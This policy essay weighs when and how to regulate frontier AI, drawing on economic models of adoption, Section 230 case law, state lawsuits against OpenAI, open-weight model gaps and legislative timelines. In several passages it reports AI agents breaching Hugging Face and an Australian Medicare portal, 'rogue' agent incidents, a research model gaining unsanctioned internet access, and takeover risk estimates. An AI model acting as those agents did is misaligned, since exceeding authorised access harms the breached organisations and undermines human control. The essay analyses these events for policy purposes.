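In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn of a disaster on the same schedule whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. In his two-period model, people are more likely to discover that a technology is harmful the more widely they adopt it, and if they adopt it fully in the first period, they know by the second whether it is harmful.

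If people can abandon the technology, learning by use favours faster adoption. A government that expects more harm than good may still want to allow it for one period, because what it learns could be worth the temporary loss. If people cannot abandon it, the effect depends on the government's starting view. An optimistic government should hold back a little in case it is wrong, while a pessimistic one that would otherwise allow nothing should permit some use to learn whether its pessimism is justified.

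The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and damage of 5 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the government should allow the technology if the chance of harm is below 20%. In the lab column, tests have a three-in-four chance of detecting harm. The figures come directly from the model's payoffs because two of the formulas in the January 2024 version of Gans's paper contain algebra errors.

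| Best first-period adoption | 15% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible adoption | 0% | 0% |
| Learning by use, irreversible adoption | 73% | 44% |
| Learning by use, reversible adoption | 100% | 100% |

At a 15% chance of harm, changing only how people learn, and not the danger or whether they can go back, moves the best policy from a complete wait to almost three-quarters adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay therefore depends heavily on an assumption that they say they made mostly for simplicity.

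Gans's assumption fits many of the internet's harms better. He notes that a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. Researchers could measure the effect of Facebook's arrival at American colleges only because whole campuses had joined.

The same case shows a weakness in Gans's argument. In his model, full adoption reveals the harm within one period, early enough to act on. The study of Facebook's effect on students appeared 18 years after the site launched. By then, social media had already become hard for people to quit on their own. If people are slow to learn about a technology's harms and find it hard to quit, wide adoption can lock them in before they know much about those harms.

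Gans also focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares to the feared effects of the internet, rather than on catastrophes. Learning by use is much less attractive when use could cause an irreversible disaster.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning from both larger scale and the passage of time. A company decides each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

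The regulator could tax the technology, cap its final size or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself with the information it has, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company pays no tax or penalty as long as it stays below the cap.

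They prove two theorems about this policy:

1. **It gives the best possible guarantee.** The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly how biased it is. An adaptive speed limit does at least as well in the worst case as any other policy the regulator could choose.
2. **The regulator has no reason to abandon it later.** Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one for which this is always true. This theorem assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of sizes.

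The argument for the first theorem starts with a company that knows no more than the regulator. In that case, no policy can guarantee a better result than the path the regulator would choose for itself. If the company knows more and goes slower than the cap, it must have seen bad news or want to wait for more information. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason for it to slow down is a good enough reason for society too. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result. If it learns good news instead, the cap still limits its speed.

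The second theorem matters because companies can tell when a regulator's commitment is weak. If a regulator is likely to change its policy midway, a company may speed up or slow down just to influence the next policy. Any other policy with the same guarantee must impose the same cap but may add payments or charges below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator would later be tempted to change those payments or charges, which a cap alone doesn't have.

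These are strong results about the form of a rule, but they do not establish how fast is too fast. A regulator who agreed with Gans could set a high cap, and one who agreed with Acemoglu and Lensman a low one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should choose the limit and how to enforce it. A policy with the best worst-case guarantee may do worse in ordinary cases than, for example, a well-judged tax. The first theorem also would not hold for a company more cautious than society, since the company might hold back a technology that would benefit most people.

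### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Slowing down can give society time to learn whether a technology is dangerous and give researchers time to make it safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies the case in which nobody knows how good researchers will be at making it safer.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its growing computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The regulator makes two promises. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline, so that no stage of development arrives more than a year late and a foreign rival does not overtake. The monthly risk is roughly

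(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development makes catastrophe more likely. The first danger increases because each model is in use for longer. The second danger is lower in any given month but lasts for more months, so its total is unchanged. In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the research achieved nothing.

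The scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's example covers roughly the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgment that a regime of risk limits could cut this chance to 40%.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends partly on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Without that research, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted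 value, 30 months is not enough, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule, one year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so development work that would have taken half its capacity takes only an eighth after a year's delay. The rest goes to more safety research. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%.

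A later pause can be better than an immediate one. If safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful, a 12-month pause reduces overall risk most when it starts in the tenth month. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The gain is small, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

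These percentages are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Lowering the starting risk would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. But the thresholds do depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

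The ceiling also offers less protection than it seems to. It limits the combined risk of catastrophe from three companies to about 5% a month, so even if each company stayed just below its share for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe could still reach 77%. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would make the level of protection clearer.

### Which assumptions drive the disagreements

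| Model | What improves the odds | What people cannot undo | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | Adoption, in some sectors | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | Information from use | Adoption, in one version | Often adopt faster, especially if people can go back |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Information from both time and use | Any increase in scale | Cap the pace and revise the cap |
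| Gan | Safety research | Catastrophe | Use delay for safety research, if it is productive enough |

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about where information comes from and what the passage of time does. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is reassuring evidence about the danger, and the only loss is some output. In Gans's model, such a year gives no information about the danger. It helps if researchers use it well, and otherwise it is another year of exposure to that risk.

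The models also differ in whether they focus on the use of AI or its development. A government could let companies develop stronger AI while keeping it out of schools and banks, as Acemoglu and Lensman's model would allow. It could also let everyone use today's AI systems while limiting the development of the next ones, which is closer to Gan's concern. Evidence for delaying use is not necessarily evidence for delaying development, or vice versa. For example, learning by use is a good reason to release a chatbot widely if its harms are mild and visible, but a poor reason to build a much more powerful system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

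None of the four models includes the chance that an unneeded rule survives, which changed the answer so much in the worked example. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, the government changes its policy as soon as the evidence changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator never wants to abandon its policy, but their theorem does not cover a regulator that wants to raise the cap and lacks the votes. Gan's regulator commits to a rule in advance, but only for a few years.

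The internet's history suggests this omission is serious. An agency that could raise or lower a speed limit as it learned more would come fairly close to carrying out the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. If changing the limit took an act of Congress, the first one might last for decades, as the 180-day rule has.

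## How far does frontier AI resemble the early internet?

The models of regulatory timing depend on how people learn about harm and what they can undo, and people often base their assumptions about both on the internet's history. That history is useful only where AI is similar enough. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warning that governments often rely on "shallow analogies to past technologies".

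### Who provides the content?

A forum stores what people post, while a chatbot composes its own answers. Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. A company that trains and runs a model seems at least partly responsible for what the model writes, so Section 230 probably does not cover the output.

At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is therefore not protected. But he only asked the lawyer to assume this as part of a question about YouTube's recommendations, so the remark has no legal force.

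Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, take the same view. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Cox as saying in 2023 that when someone challenges content ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden has said that the law protects sites that host users' speech and should not protect companies from the consequences of their own products.

The best counterargument compares chatbots to search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran a man's name together with words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same web page. An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because its software had only extracted text that others wrote. The law professor Jess Miers argues that chatbots deserve similar protection, since they respond to a user's prompt and draw on other people's writing.

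A lawyer who is suing Google over false AI statements writes in the Daily Journal that AI companies may defend themselves by saying a chatbot only "remixes" its training data. The lawyer argues that this defense should fail if the false claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it. People also make new statements out of words they have heard before, and they are still liable for them.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has a stronger objection. When a forum is immune, the victim of a libel can still sue whoever wrote it. If a chatbot invents the libel and its developer is immune, the victim may have nobody to sue. A user who asks a chatbot to write an insult shares the blame, but many users only ask an honest question.

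### Early court rulings

According to the Daily Journal article, no court has explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. In two prominent defamation cases, the companies relied on other defences.

The first was *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which OpenAI won in a Georgia court. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

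The second case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), is ongoing. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor. He had complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and had written to its legal department weeks before the first of these statements. Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not properly alleged damages, publication to others or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). It did not cite Section 230 as a ground for dismissal, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

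In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let Starbuck's suit against Google proceed. The bar was low, because Delaware only requires at this stage that success be conceivable. Some of Starbuck's evidence is also odd. He says the chatbot produced a statement admitting that it had made false claims about him to 2,843,917 users, which Google says is unreliable. But his complaints to Google could help him prove what the company knew, whereas they would not have mattered under Section 230 as courts read it after *Zeran*.

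Two rulings that one judge issued on the same day in March 2026 suggest where Section 230's protection ends. In both cases, the plaintiffs said they were victims of fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text from the scammers' instructions. The judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, since the text was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 barred their claims.

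The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains that their success against Section 230 led to the defeat. A 1998 federal securities law barred their state-law claims if Meta had made false statements that persuaded people to buy shares. In July, another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground.

A German court has gone further than the American ones. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports on two publishers that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked to subscription traps and fraud. In June a Munich court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because the AI had evaluated search results and put them in its own words. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, although a similar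 defence had worked for OpenAI in Georgia. Google said it would appeal.

The table gives the likely position in the United States. The rulings it cites are from trial courts, so appeals courts could still disagree. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the first, *Ryan v. X*, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit against xAI.

| What the AI does | Does Section 230 protect the company? | Basis |
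|---|---|---|
| Moderates users' posts | Yes | *Ryan v. X* (2024) |
| Promotes an advertisement that someone else wrote | Yes | *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026) |
| Writes part of a user's advertisement | Probably not | *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) |
| Turns a real photograph into a sexual image | Unsettled | Three teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 |
| Invents a false claim about someone | Very probably not | The wording of the statute |

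Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove the immunity from claims involving generative AI. It failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected to passing it without a full debate (Fortune, 2025). The bill covered the "use" of generative AI as well as its provision, so it might also have exposed a forum to liability for using AI to translate or moderate its users' posts.

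Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, still wants Congress to legislate. In Senate testimony published as *Learning From Section 230*, he argued that the statute's text already excludes AI output but, citing *Zeran*, warned that courts may not follow it. A narrow bill would remove this risk and have few drawbacks.

### Lawsuits came sooner

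Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Facebook was almost 20 years old when a large group of states sued Meta in 2023.

Families had gone to court earlier. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including some that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November, about a year after Garcia sued, and agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. Her suit contributed to the change in the product, as did public criticism and pressure from legislators.

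Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits while creditors divide what is left, so plaintiffs who have not yet settled may recover little.

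The states brought larger suits on 14 October 2026, when eight attorneys general, all but one of them Republicans, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company faces dozens of private suits and that British Columbia sued it in September.

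Some of the states want limits on how OpenAI develops its models, as well as a safer chatbot. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports demands that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida has asked a court to bar the company from developing models without third-party guardrails.

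If the main mistake in early internet regulation was to block lawsuits before courts had worked out sensible rules, AI regulation has so far avoided it. But the law on AI liability is about as unsettled as the law on online services was in 1995. Prodigy, like AI companies now, was sued early, and its loss led Congress to grant online services immunity from such suits. A very large verdict against an AI company could prompt a similar response.

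Lawsuits also do nothing about the other early choice, to leave matters such as privacy without rules. Neither the *Starbuck* ruling nor the Character.AI settlements create a general duty to test a model before release. The states are asking judges to create something like such a duty, but consumer protection law is an awkward way to do it because judges in different states could give OpenAI conflicting orders, none of which would apply to its competitors.

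Plaintiffs can also lose for reasons unrelated to Section 230. After a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. New York's highest court dismissed the Buffalo shooting cases on causation, but ChatGPT's alleged role in planning an attack is more direct than a social network's role in spreading racist posts.

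### Slow and sudden harms

Most of the internet's lasting harms were spread across many people and took years to measure. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, for example, came out 18 years after the site launched. Some harms from chatbots will probably follow the same pattern. If talking to a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier, no one will be able to prove it from a single conversation, and researchers may need years to find out.

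AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can cause harm much faster than the early internet usually did. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said its models had breached three companies during security tests. The early internet had sudden incidents too, such as the Morris worm, but the worm did limited damage. Many AI researchers fear that a much more capable system could do damage that nobody can repair.

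Such a disaster has not happened, and its probability is very uncertain. But if it is a real possibility, the internet is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to wait. Americans could spend 20 years learning about social media because its harms, though serious for some people, still left the country able to change course.

Liability also works less well as harm gets larger, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. These numbers are invented. The expected damage is

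0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

but the company's own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

A $4 billion safety measure that removes the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the company, even if courts were certain to hold the company fully liable. Character.AI shows the same problem on a small scale. Ordinary liability therefore suits chatbot harms better than catastrophes, which need rules that apply before the harm occurs (ex ante rules).

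It is also unclear how existing law applies to agents. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person, not the AI tool, accesses a computer. Techdirt notes that the hard part is identifying that person. The Act punishes intentional access, so it may not cover an intrusion that nobody intended. Victims could still sue for negligence, and Section 230 would be a weak defence because hacking a company is not publishing someone else's words.

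### What companies disclose

The major social networks did not exist in the 1990s, so nobody could test their effect on depression. Later, companies studied the effects of their products but published little of what they found. Meta's research on Instagram and teenage girls became public in 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it.

Leading AI companies now publish risk assessments with many of their new models, and some describe what went wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Such disclosures weaken one half of the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators can learn about some dangers while the technology is still changing quickly. Waiting a short time before regulating is therefore more useful than it was for the internet, though a long delay is harder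 to justify.

Companies still largely control what the public learns and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. A company that discloses many incidents may also look worse than one that discloses none, which gives careful companies a reason to say less.

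In a risk assessment, a developer can test whether a model helps with hacking before anyone uses it, but testing whether years of use will make teenagers unhappy is much harder. For slow harms of that kind, regulators may know as little about chatbots today as they knew about social networks in 2006.

### An industry of a few large companies

Supporters of immunity in the 1990s could make an infant-industry argument, that a new industry needs temporary protection until it can bear normal costs. The argument did not fit companies like Prodigy, whose owners, IBM and Sears, could afford lawyers. It was more convincing for the thousands of small websites and forums that people were starting, since one lawsuit could close them.

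Frontier AI is much more concentrated than the early internet was. Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, whereas fewer than 2% of the American start-ups in Masnick's sample raised even $100 million. OpenAI's round came two years after Cox had said that Section 230 would not protect ChatGPT, so investors clearly did not need a liability shield to fund frontier AI.

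American AI developers may have needed the absence of other rules. They raised this money without federal licensing or mandatory tests, so their success is evidence against the need for immunity but not against light-touch regulation generally.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few large companies, which are easier to inspect than thousands of websites, much as a small number of nuclear plants were easier to control than millions of cars. But large companies can also lobby from the start, whereas in 1996 the companies that would benefit most from Section 230 were small or did not exist. Chesterman observes that technology companies now accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. AI regulation may therefore already face the kind of political resistance that took 20 years to build up against internet regulation.

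Many smaller businesses build applications on frontier models, and others publish open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run. The cost of defending a lawsuit could still ruin one of these businesses. Legislators could help by letting courts dismiss weak cases early or by creating a conditional safe harbour, without extending either protection to the largest developers.

### The case for the comparison and the case against it

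Masnick writes in Techdirt that Section 230 is meant to end bad lawsuits early and to put liability on whoever did the wrong. His argument does not depend on whether a service is a forum, and the same principle could apply to AI. If someone tells an agent to attack a competitor's website, the law should look first to that person. Masnick also doubts that the agents in the July incidents went "rogue", since they were using any means available to pursue goals people had given them.

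Liability can also make AI companies remove too much. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. The filter protected him from further libels, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood. In *Zeran*, the Fourth Circuit feared that liability would lead internet services to remove lawful speech in a very similar way.

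Thierer argues more broadly for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. Fraud, discrimination and defective products are already unlawful whether or not AI is involved. Thierer can also point to the laws of 1986, which show how badly legislators can misjudge a technology's future.

These arguments work well for most everyday uses of AI, but less well for the development of frontier models. Masnick's principle applies when someone other than the developer does wrong, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had built them, set the goal and run the test. Thierer's approach works when harms appear early enough, and are small enough, for the law to deal with them afterwards. The internet mostly met that condition, but this doesn't show that the next technology will.

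Carson argues that the comparison supports early action because it shows a mistake Congress should avoid. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law" because it determined who could govern an industry before anyone knew what the industry would become. He thinks Congress would repeat the mistake if it displaced state AI laws without putting a federal framework in their place. He goes too far in saying that this would leave a complete legal vacuum, since federal law would still apply and the effect on state law would depend on the statute's wording. But the ban on internet access taxes, which states could not opt out of, supports his basic point.

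Chesterman, discussing Maas's book, adds that the early internet seemed to open up new territory, while AI mostly changes activities that existing law already covers, such as medicine, driving and finance. This difference supports Thierer's view that most uses of AI need no special statute, but it also weakens the case for a special immunity. A company that wants courts to rely on existing law has to accept liability under it.

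## When would delay make AI regulation infeasible?

Relying on existing law while AI develops makes sense only if governments can still act later. With the internet they usually could, but the FTC's failed case against Meta shows that delay can rule out a remedy. A rule becomes infeasible, and not just expensive, when nobody can enforce it, when it would start too late to prevent the harm, or when no legislature is able to pass it.

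*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so the list concentrates on what a halt would require. The paper rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve either dangerous models that already exist or cheaper ways to build them. It rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

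### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the clearest case in which a rule can come too late. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer can monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model only while it controls access. Publishing the weights ends that control permanently. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A court could order the developer to take the file down, but that would not remove copies other people had already made.

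A ban on publishing a particular model therefore can't work once the model is published, though a legislature can still restrict the next one. How long it has to do so depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several estimates of this gap. *How far behind are open models?* adds a comparison across 17 benchmarks, some of them private.

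| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
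| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks may be more accurate, since developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. The estimates differ on whether the gap is closing, but all of them are under a year, less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law.

Averages can also hide a sudden jump. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and AISI counts that model among the largest advances it has measured. With a seven-month lag, a comparable open model would be available around November 2026, although AISI warns that past gaps do not predict whether open developers can repeat such a jump. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model for hacking at the time. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that it was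 still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

Attackers already use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers a November report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen more attacks by AI agents since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to publicly available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A ban on open weights would not have stopped all of these attacks, because some attackers got access to models through illegal resellers.

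The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. So it may be too late to keep these models away from criminals, but governments can still require hospitals or water companies to fix known flaws, and those organizations may have to do so quickly. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 took security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

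Restricting open models also has drawbacks. Companies can run these models privately without sending data to a developer, researchers can examine them, and nobody can withdraw them from a user who depends on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems like the one that stopped that attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals, but a blanket ban would have taken a useful defence from a company as technically skilled as Hugging Face. A requirement to test the most capable models before publishing them would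 preserve more of these benefits.

### Cheaper training

Developers can train a model of a given ability with less computing power each year, thanks to better methods and data. This matters for rules that depend on the size of a training run, such as the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the computing power needed after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

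| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing power needed after 18 months | Time until a thousandth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35% | 10 years |
| 10 times | 3% | 3 years |
| 50 times | 0.3% | 1.8 years |
| 60 times | 0.2% | 1.7 years |

At the low end, a law based on training size could work for most of a decade with little revision. At the high end, companies far below the frontier could build a model as dangerous as today's best while a new regulator was still hiring staff.

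The data behind these figures are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly gains of 2 to 400 times depending on which models it compared, with a median of about 10, and calls its own method "quite unreliable". It is also unclear how much small developers benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gain up to 2023 came from two innovations that help large models more than small ones. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design on a small training run and 26 times as efficient on a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a small developer gets much less of the gain than the overall figure implies. But the experiments used tiny models, and the study extrapolated the trend to runs about 100,000 times larger.

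Small developers can also catch up by training on the output of a stronger model. An early example kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the computing power. Someone else must build the stronger model first, so limits on leading developers would also slow the small ones that use this method.

Barnett estimates that training a model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Any rule controlling who runs a dangerous model is therefore much closer to infeasible than a rule controlling who trains it.

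### The frontier is still concentrated

Building the next models costs more, even as matching last year's gets cheaper. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Very few companies can spend that much.

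A handful of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the machines and memory those factories need. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Most computing power is in large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing, and smugglers have hidden others. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. That uncertainty is a reason to start keeping records, which is cheap, but a weaker reason to adopt Barnett's proposal to limit direct chip sales to small buyers, which would burden universities and start-ups now.

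A law that applies to the largest developers could therefore still be enforceable in 2030, but one meant to keep the abilities of 2026 models scarce probably would not be. People who disagree about whether it will soon be too late to regulate AI are often thinking of different laws.

OpenAI has also shown that a developer can pause training. According to Axios, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. On 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

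These pauses are good evidence that a halt is technically simple while training takes place in data centres that a few companies control. They are weaker evidence on whether a government could impose one, because OpenAI made the decision itself, could reverse it at any time, and lost only 11 days in September. A company facing a year's halt while its competitors carried on would have much more reason to resist or move abroad.

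### Legislative time and technical time

A rule can be enforceable and still arrive too late. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design or data work, at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had documented only that September, scored about 21%, so much of the rise came between these two models.

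Congress did not pass a general law on frontier AI in those 13 months. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Another group of representatives released the outline of a stronger bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a full draft about two weeks later.

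*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes time as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. If it passed by July 2027, which would be fast, most of it would apply from January 2029. By the central estimate above, developers would then need only about 3% of the computing power they had needed at passage to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold in the text would be badly out of date when it took effect.

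But much of that delay is useful, because a new regulator needs staff, tests and standards. Starting sooner could produce a law that nobody is ready to apply, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. The draft partly solves this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. That division is sensible because the power to halt a model needs much less preparation than a full testing programme.

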